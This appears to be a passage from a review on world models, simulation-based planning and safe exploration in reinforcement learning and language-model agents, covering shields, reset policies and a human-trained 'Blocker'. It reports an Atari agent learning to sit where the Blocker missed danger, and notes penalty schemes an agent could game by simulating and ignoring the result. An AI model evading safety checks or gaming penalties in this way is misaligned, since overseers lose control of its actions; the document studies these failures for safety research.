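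The NEUBAY algorithm continues each rollout until the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, which typically happens after 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 sets of recorded data, it did about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated their rewards.

NEUBAY also doesn't penalize actions for being unfamiliar, which makes it less cautious. In the slot-machine example, it tries the unknown machine for a while and leaves if the payout is poor. The cautious methods never try it, so they miss out whenever it is better. NEUBAY's approach makes sense when a bad trial costs a few coins, but it would be a poor rule for an agent with permission to delete databases.

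Other researchers reduce the number of predictions that feed into one another. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), the model predicts the result of a chunk of several actions at once. Over rollouts of 50 and 100 steps, chunks of five or ten actions produced smaller errors and better policies than single actions did. Chunks of 25 reduced the errors further but didn't improve the policies, because there are far more possible sequences of 25 actions, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which are good. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that predicts an entire sequence at once and also accumulates less error than a one-step model.

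These methods make much longer rollouts practical, but not safe in general. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* still treats compounding error as a central cause of failure.

### Language models as simulators

Language models can predict what a program or website will do without training on it, although they are better at predicting the next step than a whole procedure. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 and two older versions of Claude. The models correctly chose which of two web pages would follow an action 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they wrote out a full procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the software's instructions, but 85% to 95% did when the models were given a relevant tutorial.

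The researchers also used the models' simulations to choose actions. Success fell when the simulations went beyond two steps, or beyond three if the models had tutorials. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 45.8% of a set of computer tasks without tutorials or simulation. Tutorials alone raised this by 0.3 percentage points and simulation alone by 0.5. Simulation informed by tutorials, which supplied facts from outside the model, raised it by 3.5.

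When Chen and Chen had models score four possible actions in ALFWorld, they also tried placebo notes. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no notes.

| Note on each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
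| The model's simulations, swapped between actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true result, but with success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| The true result, but without newly visible objects | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| The true result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The models' own simulations did no better than neutral text. Hiding the newly visible objects showed which information the models lacked. Llama often couldn't predict whether an action would work. The two larger models usually could, and they gained most from information they couldn't have inferred, such as the contents of an unopened cupboard.

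In one case, Llama was standing at a garbage can that held the CD it needed. Without notes, it correctly gave its highest score to taking the CD. It then simulated going to the garbage can, where it already was. The real game would have returned "Nothing happens," but Llama described arriving and finding the CD, and this useless move then had the highest score.

Simulation helped more over whole games, mostly by reminding the agent of what it had already seen, but even this benefit is uncertain. Gemma solved 70.9% of games when it scored several actions without notes, 76.9% when it simulated them first, and 77.6% when it took its first choice. For Gemma, simulating only made up for the harm from scoring. The experiment covered one predictable text game and three fairly small open models that looked one step ahead, so stronger models may gain more.

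### Plans that succeed only in the model

Outcomes are harder to predict when they depend on other decision-makers. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the next board position and checked the predictions with a program that applies the rules.

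Given every player's orders, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained on records of human games, predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time. Given only the agent's own orders, it was right 20.8% of the time. In the phases when armies move and fight, that fell to 1.8%, slightly below the accuracy of simply predicting that the other players do nothing. When a smaller Qwen model was trained on 16 times as many examples, its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 88.4% with everyone's orders, but only from 20.1% to 25.4% with the agent's own.

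The researchers then let an agent play from 500 starting positions inside each language model. The agent succeeded if it held at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) after ten phases as at the start. When the larger Qwen model simulated the other players, the agent succeeded in 82.8% of its imagined games. It succeeded in only 42.2% when the researchers replayed the same orders in the rules program, against opponents who responded to the real board. With GPT-6 Sol as the world model, the success rate fell from 83.6% to 39.8%.

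An agent that played directly in the rules program succeeded 65.0% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the imagined plans, because the replayed orders were fixed and the agent couldn't react when the game went differently. That doesn't explain why the models overestimated their success, though. When Qwen was given the other players' orders during planning, its overestimate largely disappeared. It succeeded in 55.6% of imagined games, and its plans succeeded in 50.6% of replays, still below the rate for direct play.

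The experiment also shows model exploitation directly. When the agent chose among more candidate orders without knowing what the others would do, the predicted gain from its choice rose but the real gain did not.

Imagined games were more useful as practice. A policy trained on 1,000 real games succeeded 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, and adding 1,000 real ones instead raised it to 54.0%. A policy trained on 2,000 imagined games and no real ones reached only 47.5%. The opponents were copies of one fixed program, so human players might expose more errors.

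### Where only real feedback will do

When the world changes, only a new observation can correct the model. More planning won't help, as the shortcut maze shows. An ensemble won't reveal the change either, because all its models learned from the old maze and predict the same wall. A timer like the one in Dyna-Q+ is more useful, and an agent can use one without repeating dangerous actions. The database agent could record when it last checked each fact it relies on, such as whether the backup worked, and check again before deleting anything if too much time has passed.

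Actions missing from the training data are another case. Ni, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the players' orders with ones nobody had given, and used the rules program to find out what would have happened. When the new orders made no difference to the next board, the larger Qwen model still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time, or 29.4% when it knew everyone else's orders. Records of past games alone can't show what other orders would have led to, because they contain only the results of orders that players actually gave. The rules program can, but few real environments have such a program.

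The more other people or programs affect a result, the more an agent needs real feedback to predict it. Ni, Liu and colleagues also predicted prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Knowing what other traders did over the next hour improved a small Qwen model's accuracy by about 22 percentage points when the trader it was advising did nothing, but by only about one point when that trader placed a large order. A large order mostly determines the price, so the prediction depended less on what other traders did.

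Running the command on a copy of the customer database shows how many rows it deletes, but only a reversible change to the live system can show whether the acquired shop's ordering system fails a week later.

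## Can an agent learn when to stop imagining and act?

The mail-order company could calculate whether a simulation was worth running because it had figures for the risk, the catch rate and the cost. Agents rarely have such figures. Some researchers have trained agents by trial and error to decide how much to imagine before each real action. Others have given language models a simulator without special training and measured whether the models use it well.

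### A manager that chooses between acting and imagining

The first agent to learn this for a sequence of actions was the Imagination-based Planner, which Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*. It has four parts:

- The *manager* chooses whether to act or imagine. If it imagines, it also picks a starting point, which can be the real state or a state imagined since the last real action.
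- The *controller* proposes an action from that starting point.
- The *imagination* is a world model that predicts the next state and the reward.
- The *memory* adds each result, real or imagined, to a history that the manager and the controller use at the next step.

The manager's choice of starting point determines the plan's structure. If it always starts from the real state, the agent compares alternative next actions. If it always continues from the latest imagined state, the agent follows one long sequence of actions. Switching between the two produces a tree, in which the agent can abandon a bad sequence and try another.

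Pascanu and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated spaceship that has to reach its mothership while five planets pull it off course. Each action fires the thrusters once, and the ship then drifts for 11 time steps. Strong thrusts use up fuel, and the thrusters are slightly unpredictable. The agent could fire up to three times, and in the main experiment it could imagine up to two firings before each real one.

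Training used two losses, which are scores to be minimized. The *task loss* adds a penalty for fuel to the ship's final distance from the mothership. The *resource loss* is a penalty of τ for each imagined step. The manager learned to minimize the sum of the two, while the controller and the memory learned from the task loss alone. The world model learned separately, by predicting the states that followed real firings. Only the manager, therefore, was penalized for imagining. This training pushes it toward imagining only when the value of the computation is positive, although it never calculates that value.

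When there was no penalty for imagining, the task loss fell each time the researchers allowed more imagined steps. The agent often used its first two firings to reach open space, where the planets' gravity complicates the flight less, and its last to head for the mothership. As the researchers raised τ, the penalty for imagining, the agent imagined less and its task loss rose. When τ was high, it stopped imagining altogether. Trees worked better than chains, and chains better than comparing single actions, especially when the agent could imagine more steps.

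### The metacontroller and Thinker

The planner extended the *metacontroller*, which Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) describe in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*. The metacontroller made only one decision per task, a single thruster firing, and its manager chose how many times to revise that firing in imagination. The manager could also choose between world models, weighing each model's accuracy against the computation it required.

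Their results show why a fixed amount of imagining is wasteful. The agent gained little after two or three imagined steps when there were one or two planets, but needed at least five to eight when there were four or five. A better world model also made imagining more useful. In the five-planet task, where a loss below 0.15 put the ship on target, an agent that fired immediately had an average loss of 0.583. Imagining with a crude model reduced this to 0.375, with a better learned model to 0.117, and with an exact simulator to 0.068.

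*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) applied a similar idea to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent learns its world model during training. At each imagined step, it picks a move and decides whether to continue from the result or return to the real position. After 50 million frames of training, it solved 94.5% of levels, while the same learning algorithm without a world model solved 56.7%. It also learned to return to the real position whenever its imagined moves led to a position it couldn't recover from.

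But Thinker has no manager. It always takes 19 imagined steps before each real one, so it learns how to imagine but not when to stop. Chung and colleagues list this fixed number of steps among its limitations. In their tests, nine imagined steps per real one were enough to reach the best performance.

### What a learned gate is trained to avoid

A manager trained in this way learns to avoid harm only to the extent that the harm increases the task loss. In the spaceship task, passing very close to a planet doesn't increase the loss if the ship still arrives. If the mail-order company rewarded its agent for each old record removed and set no penalty for losing active customers, imagining those losses wouldn't improve the agent's score. The manager would learn to delete records without simulating first, because that avoids the penalty for simulating.

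The manager can't refuse an action either. It can only delay acting while the controller looks for a better action, and the planner has to act once it reaches its limit of imagined steps. A gate that can veto an agent's action has more power than the manager, even if its predictions are no better.

A manager also needs mistakes to learn from. Pascanu and colleagues trained their agent for 100,000 rounds of 1,000 flights, or 100 million flights, in a simulator that served as the real world. A company can't let an agent practice on that many real databases. Even 1,000 real deletions may be too few to reveal a rare harm. If one deletion in a thousand is harmful, the agent has a 37% chance of never meeting a harmful one, and would then learn that simulating is a waste of time. Training in a simulator avoids the damage, but the agent learns only about the harms that the simulator's builders included.

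### Nine models with an exact simulator

Language models already have general knowledge, so they might be able to judge when to simulate without millions of practice runs. The January 2026 study by Qian and colleagues tested this on nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The forecasts came from an exact copy of the environment, so poor results had to come from how the models used the forecasts.

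The models attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and a small version of Sokoban. In the *hidden* mode, the model didn't know that a simulator existed. In the *optional* mode, it could simulate an action or execute it. In the *forced* mode, it was instructed to simulate before executing. Each attempt lasted at most 15 turns, and simulated actions counted as turns.

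The table shows how often each model used the simulator at least once when it had the option, and its average success in each mode.

| Model | Used when optional | Success, hidden | Success, optional | Success, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
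| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

With the option to simulate, six models did worse, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models gained one or two percentage points on average. Each model attempted each task only once per mode, so gains that small could be chance. The effect on GPT-5 varied by task. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but fell slightly in the 3D scenes. Llama-4-Maverick simulated in almost every attempt and lost eight points.

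Forcing the models to simulate made all nine worse. Qian and colleagues conclude that compulsory simulation amplifies the mistakes models already make when simulation is optional. They don't treat the number of turns as a main cause because they found no meaningful difference in it between the modes, but their averages are evidence that it mattered. When forced, GPT-4o-mini averaged 14.4 turns per attempt, of which 12.3 were simulations. That left about two real actions, too few for most of the tasks. GPT-5 simulated less and had about seven real actions. On the frozen lake, where it averaged only 1.7 simulations per attempt, it succeeded 91% of the time in the forced mode, its highest rate in any mode.

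The turn limit penalized imagining, as τ did for the spaceship, because each simulated action used up a real one. The models were bad at judging when a simulation was worth a real action. The results from forced simulation don't show that compulsory simulation would do as much harm where a simulation takes a few seconds and uses up nothing else, as when a company makes its agent try every deletion on a copy first.

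Qian and colleagues also compared individual attempts with and without the simulator to find out what went wrong. They sorted 60 cases by hand and had GPT-4o label the rest, which agreed with their own main label about 82% of the time. The failures fell into three stages:

- *Deciding what to simulate.* Models simulated when they had no need to, didn't when they should have, or asked for something too vague to be useful. They often simulated only their first guess, when comparing several would have been more likely to expose a mistake.
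- *Interpreting the result.* Some models misread a correct forecast, or trusted their original belief over it.
- *Acting on it.* Models planned the same step again and again, got stuck in loops of repeated actions, or lost track of the goal.

Attempts with more simulations succeeded less often. This doesn't prove that the extra simulations caused the failures, because a model struggling with a hard task would also use more of them.

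The researchers ran a similar test with questions about images, using a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used the generator, and access to it barely changed any model's accuracy.

### Newer models

OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released the nine models between May 2024 and August 2025, and the study left out Claude and Gemini because of their cost. Later models use simulators much better, at least in games. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested several on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays, and every real move counts against it. A level's score depends on the square of the ratio between a human player's moves and the agent's, so an agent that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25 out of 100.

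Lehmann and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 25 games under four arrangements. Each world model was a short program that the agent could check against what had happened so far in the game and search for a plan. Opus scored 79.1 without a world model, 85.4 when it could write its own, and 88.5 when it could ask a second agent to build or repair one. It scored 83.1 when the system called in the second agent automatically after every wrong prediction.

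Automatic repair produced much more accurate world models than repair on request, but Opus finished fewer games with them, and the computing cost about 39% more. A program can predict every move correctly and still be wrong about what wins the game. The advantage of repair on request over automatic repair is uncertain, because each was run only once and the difference could disappear with another selection of games. The advantage of repair on request over having no world model is more certain.

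In an update, Lehmann and colleagues tested four newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and ran each arrangement three times. Every combination of model and arrangement averaged at least 98.7, so the remaining differences were in the number of moves. The GPT models used fewer moves when they had a world model. The Claude models didn't build one unless prompted, but they used fewer moves when the system maintained one automatically.

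These results revise the January findings in two ways. Access to a simulator no longer seems to confuse the best models. Making a simulator part of the routine can also help a model that wouldn't have chosen to use one, although here the player could ignore the advice and simulated moves didn't count against its score. The games still provide little evidence about irreversible harm, because a player who loses can use one move to restart the level.

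Imagining is also becoming cheaper. Opus 5 finished all 25 games for about $2,986 of computing, and less than four months later GPT-6.2 Sol finished them in slightly fewer moves for about $31. An agent has much less reason to stop imagining early at such prices, unless time is short.

### Training a language model to look ahead

Qian and colleagues suggested training as a remedy, and other researchers tried it during 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, trained small language models to choose a lookahead length K before each action, where K = 0 means acting at once. The training had three stages:

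1. For each step in a set of expert demonstrations, the researchers tried every lookahead length in a learned world model. They kept the length that made the expert's action most likely, after subtracting a small price for each imagined step.
2. They trained the agent to imitate the expert's actions and to predict these lengths.
3. The agent then practised in the environment by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step was the task reward, minus a price times K, minus a fixed charge for taking another step.

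With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 88.6% of 140 household tasks in ALFWorld. The best competing method, which teaches a model the environment's dynamics without explicit imagination, completed 82.1%. On a simulated shopping site, the agent succeeded 68.1% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the closest competitor.

When the researchers left out the third stage, success in ALFWorld fell to 71.4%, one task more than the same model completed after only imitating experts. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning is crucial for learning when to imagine, but the third stage also trains the agent's choice of actions, which could account for much of the gain. Their comparison with fixed lookahead lengths is more direct evidence. Success with a fixed lookahead peaked at about three steps and then fell as the world model's errors accumulated,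 while the adaptive agent did better and processed less text.

### The price of not looking

Liu and colleagues penalized their agent for imagining. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Much to Imagine*, found that a gate trained with only such a penalty can learn to imagine too little. Their system answered questions about photographs, such as what a person would see after turning left, and could use a world model to generate the missing view. When the system always generated views, they helped in only 14% of cases and were unnecessary in 54%.

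The researchers then trained a small model as a gate, which either skipped the world model or chose a few movements for it to show. The gate earned 1 point if the system's final answer was right and lost 0.1 for each imagined movement. It also lost 0.5 if it skipped the world model and the answer was wrong. Without this penalty, a wrong answer would score 0 after skipping but −0.3 after imagining three movements. A gate trained without it skipped too often in uncertain cases, and the system's accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 77.3% with the penalty.

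The penalty can also favor imagining when it doesn't improve the answer. Suppose the answer has the same probability p of being right whether or not the gate imagines. Skipping then earns an average reward of p − 0.5(1 − p), and imagining one movement earns p − 0.1, so imagining earns more whenever p is below 80%. This may partly explain why the trained gate consulted the world model on 92% of questions. The gate mainly learned to limit how much it imagined, using 3.6 generated views per question, compared with 8.9 for a method that always imagined.

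A similar penalty would give the database agent a reason to simulate before deleting. But if the penalty is larger for mistakes the agent didn't simulate, it can get the smaller penalty by running a simulation and ignoring the result. A safer design would apply the full penalty to every harmful deletion, whether or not the agent had simulated it first.

### Switching between reacting and planning

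In the navigation agent that Labiosa and Hanna trained, a gate chooses between a quick reaction and a short, medium or long plan. The reactions come from four neural networks that learned from examples of half the tasks. The gate receives a measure of the networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, for the current and recent steps. Each executed action takes one unit of time, and each planning step adds half a unit.

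| Task | Time, learned switching | Time, always reacting | Time, best fixed plan length | Share of choices that were reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

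Learned switching was the fastest in all five tasks, though only slightly in two. The uncertainty measure mattered most for pushing boxes, where removing it raised the time from 24.3 to 73.9. Like any ensemble-based measure, it can't detect a mistake that all four networks share.

When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the agent reacted without planning more often, even in unfamiliar situations where its reactions were poor. This was the right choice by the agent's own measure, because it saved more time than it lost through mistakes. An agent that deletes records would make the same trade-off if its designers penalized delays more than lost customers.

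Pushing boxes was the only task in which a mistake could be permanent, because a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out. In that task, the trained agent used only reactions and long plans, never short or medium ones. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that it had learned to avoid reactions and short plans where a mistake would end the task. The agent planned with an exact world model and learned by trial and error in a simulated puzzle, where a stuck box meant one failed attempt.

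## How can an agent learn from real trials without a mistake it cannot undo?

Unlike a player in a simulated puzzle, a robot that drives off a cliff can't try again. But Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent without prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only by trying it or something similar. *Safe exploration* means learning by trial while avoiding states that are catastrophic or that the agent can't leave.

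Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored much.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel allow the agent only those plans that will probably leave it a way home. Their agent has a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy πₒ is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

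P(the agent gets home, if it follows πₒ until T and πᵣ afterwards) ≥ δ,

where the probability averages over everything the agent believes possible. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the belief with what the agent has just observed.
2. It finds the return policy with the best chance of getting home, after deducting a penalty for uncertainty about where each action leads.
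3. It finds the exploration policy that should reveal the most while keeping the chance of return at δ or above.
4. It takes one action and starts again.

A single return policy has to cover all the possible worlds together. Suppose the agent knows there is a way back from a ledge, but the route is equally likely to be on the left or straight up. The agent shouldn't go onto the ledge, because it wouldn't know which way to take back.

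Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The penalty in step 2 replaces the exact condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The agent may therefore reject some safe plans, but every plan it accepts is δ-safe under its belief.

They tested this with a simulated rover on a map of a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could enter craters it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps.

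| Required chance of return (δ) | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that had to meet the 98% requirement only for the average of its possible worlds did just as badly, because averaging hid its uncertainty.

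The guarantee depends on the belief. If the belief leaves out loose sand, a calculated 98% chance of return doesn't measure the rover's chance of getting back across sand. Even if the 98% is correct, the risk accumulates over many trips. If each of 50 expeditions had an independent 2% chance of not returning, the rover would have only a 36% chance of surviving them all.

### A second policy that learns to undo

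Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, don't give the agent a belief about how the world works. It learns from experience how to get back. One policy, the *forward policy*, learns the task, while a *reset policy* learns to return to the starting position. They take turns:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the estimate is the probability of success.
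3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action. The trial ends early and the reset policy takes over.
4. The reset policy tries to return to the start and learns from the attempt. If it fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the system by hand.

The reset policy thus determines which of the forward policy's actions the agent can take. As it gets better at bringing the agent back, it allows actions it would have blocked before, and the agent can explore further.

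In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the agent needed half as many manual resets as one trained in the usual way and eventually did as well. In another task, where a robot runs near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets and performed better.

The method works only if the value function is right about actions the agent hasn't tried. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it is often wrong about them early in training, and that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. They reduced the problem by training 20 value functions and ending the trial if any of them gave an estimate below the threshold. With only one value function, the agent never learned to push the puck and still needed many manual resets. The method therefore makes irreversible mistakes rarer but doesn't prevent the first one. It also treats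 all manual resets as equally bad, although a robot that breaks a wine glass does more harm than one that pushes a block out of reach.

### Growing a safe region from a safe start

An agent can avoid even the first mistake if it starts somewhere safe and knows how abruptly conditions can change. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that every state has a safety score, which must stay above a threshold h. The agent can measure the score only where it goes. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model, predicts the score everywhere else and gives a range for each prediction, which is narrower close to earlier measurements. The algorithm works as follows:

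1. It starts with a set of states that the designer knows to be safe.
2. It takes the low end ℓ of the range for each state in the set. It classifies another state at distance d as safe if ℓ − Ld ≥ h, where L is the most the score can change per unit of distance.
3. It keeps only the states that the agent can reach from the old set and return from without leaving safe ground.
4. Among the states that might help to enlarge the set, it sends the agent to the one with the widest range, measures the score there, and repeats.

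Suppose ℓ is 5 above the threshold and L is 2 per metre. The algorithm then certifies everything within 2.5 metres as safe. If the score can actually fall by 10 per metre, unsafe ground may begin half a metre away, inside the certified area.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads. On a finer map of Mars, their simulated rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area around a crater. A version that didn't check whether it could return soon got stuck, and one that ignored the safety score crossed the crater's edge. These results support the method, but the guarantee doesn't cover the tested rover, because the researchers used narrower ranges than the proof requires and tuned the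 Gaussian process so that the rover would explore enough.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. Its safe set is the *region of attraction*, the states from which the current policy always brings the system back to a target, such as a pendulum standing upright. The method finds this region using a *Lyapunov function* v, which is like height in a bowl, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from a state with v at or below some threshold c lowers v, a system that starts in that region stays there and settles at the target.

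Because the agent isn't sure where a step leads, the algorithm requires v to fall even at the high end of the predicted range. The agent then tries the actions whose outcomes it is least sure of, as long as they would keep v at or below c even in the worst predicted case. The measurements narrow the predicted ranges, so the algorithm can improve the policy and certify a larger region.

In a simulation, the agent began with a model of a pendulum that had too little mass and no friction. Over 50 measurements, it enlarged the region it had certified as safe without letting the pendulum fall. The method requires a safe initial policy, smooth dynamics and ranges that contain the true values. If the ranges are too narrow, the certified region may be larger than the region that is actually safe, and an experiment near its edge could make the pendulum fall.

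The method also has to check a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed require 10,000 checks, while a system with 12 variables would require 10²⁴. The method is also hard to apply to software, which often has no useful L. For example, changing one character in a delete command can make it remove every row instead of ten.

### A shield built from a formal rule

A *shield* doesn't need smoothness, because its designer writes down what the environment can do. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in four steps:

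1. The designer states the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for what must always or never happen.
2. The designer writes an *abstraction*, a simplified model of everything the environment might do, without probabilities.
3. A program treats the two as a game in which the environment can make any move that the abstraction allows. It finds all the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever.
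4. While the agent learns and afterwards, the shield blocks every action that could lead out of those states. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. After the agent opens or closes the valve, it must leave the valve alone for three seconds. A shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second would add 6 litres, so at 94 the tank could fill up before the agent was allowed to close the valve. The shield also stops the agent from closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because the tank could run dry before the agent was allowed to reopen it.

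A computer built this shield in less than a second. In tests that also included a simulated car and a video game, shielded agents never broke the rule and learned at least as well as unshielded ones. The shield has to stay on after training, because an agent that receives the reward for the replacement action has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one.

The guarantee is absolute as long as the abstraction includes everything that can happen. If a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. The program that builds the shield counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the shield does not protect against such a fault. The mail-order company could have the same problem with a shield that forbids deleting anyone who has ordered in the last seven years. If the abstraction treated the last-order column as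 accurate, the shield would let the agent delete the 4,000 active customers with placeholder dates.

### Looking just far enough ahead

An agent with a world model can learn about some dangers in simulation before it acts. Thomas, Luo and Ma give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). At some point the car is going too fast to stop in time, although it hasn't hit anyone yet. They call such a state *irrecoverable*, because every sequence of actions from it ends in a safety violation, such as a collision. The designer lists the violations, and the agent uses its world model to work out which earlier states make them unavoidable.

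The method assumes a horizon H* within which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation, whatever the agent does. For the car, this is roughly the time it takes to stop. In training, a violation ends normal rewards, and the agent receives −C at every step from then on. The best that an unsafe plan can do is to earn the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps and then −C forever. The worst that a safe plan can do is to earn the lowest reward, r_min, forever. With discount factor γ, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if

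C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ* − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if violations follow within 10 steps, 1.7 if they can take 100, and 151 if they can take 500. Later violations need a larger penalty because discounting reduces their weight.

The imagined rollouts must also be long enough to reach the violation, but model errors grow with every step, so the method is best for dangers that show up quickly. For example, an agent that simulates ten steps past a deletion would miss a customer complaint that arrives a month later.

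To allow for model errors, Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states. The agent values each action by the worst outcome the set allows. If the set always contains the true next state, and at least one action has a worst-case value no lower than that of earning r_min forever, then the action with the highest worst-case value is safe.

In the experiments, the agent trained on the average prediction of several models, because planning for the worst prediction made it too cautious to explore. The proof doesn't cover this version. With ten-step rollouts, four simulated robots fell or hit their heads far less often than robots trained with several model-free safety methods, and they performed as well or better. They still had some accidents, partly because the agent collected its first data by acting at random.

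### A person who blocks, and a program that takes over

Saunders and colleagues had a person prevent accidents while an agent learned to play Atari video games. The person watched every frame in slow motion and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, which also gave the agent a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, on the person's decisions. It took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

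The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The agent learned both games without a single catastrophe. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that they had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

The method failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level than by going on to the second. An early Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger, and it began dying almost as often as an unsupervised agent.

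The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels. The new Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an unsupervised agent, but it didn't stop every death. While searching for points, the agent had found the Blocker's errors, much as a planner finds the errors in its world model.

In Pong, penalizing an agent heavily for catastrophic actions without blocking them did not prevent occasional catastrophes. The agent kept forgetting what it had learned and had to cause more catastrophes to relearn it. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action in a dangerous position varied between one in a billion and 30%. A low accident rate is therefore a poor reason to remove the gate that blocks such actions while the agent is still learning.

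Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour needed to train the Blocker by multiplying the time to judge one frame by the number of frames per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Training can take more labour when the agent is safer, because the Blocker gets fewer examples of danger. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one every 100,000 frames, and the same training would take 111 days. They expected training to take at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges across many rooms.

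All three catastrophes were also easy to prevent at the last moment. A person needs to understand the task much better to recognize a mistake long before it does damage.

### What full exploration risks

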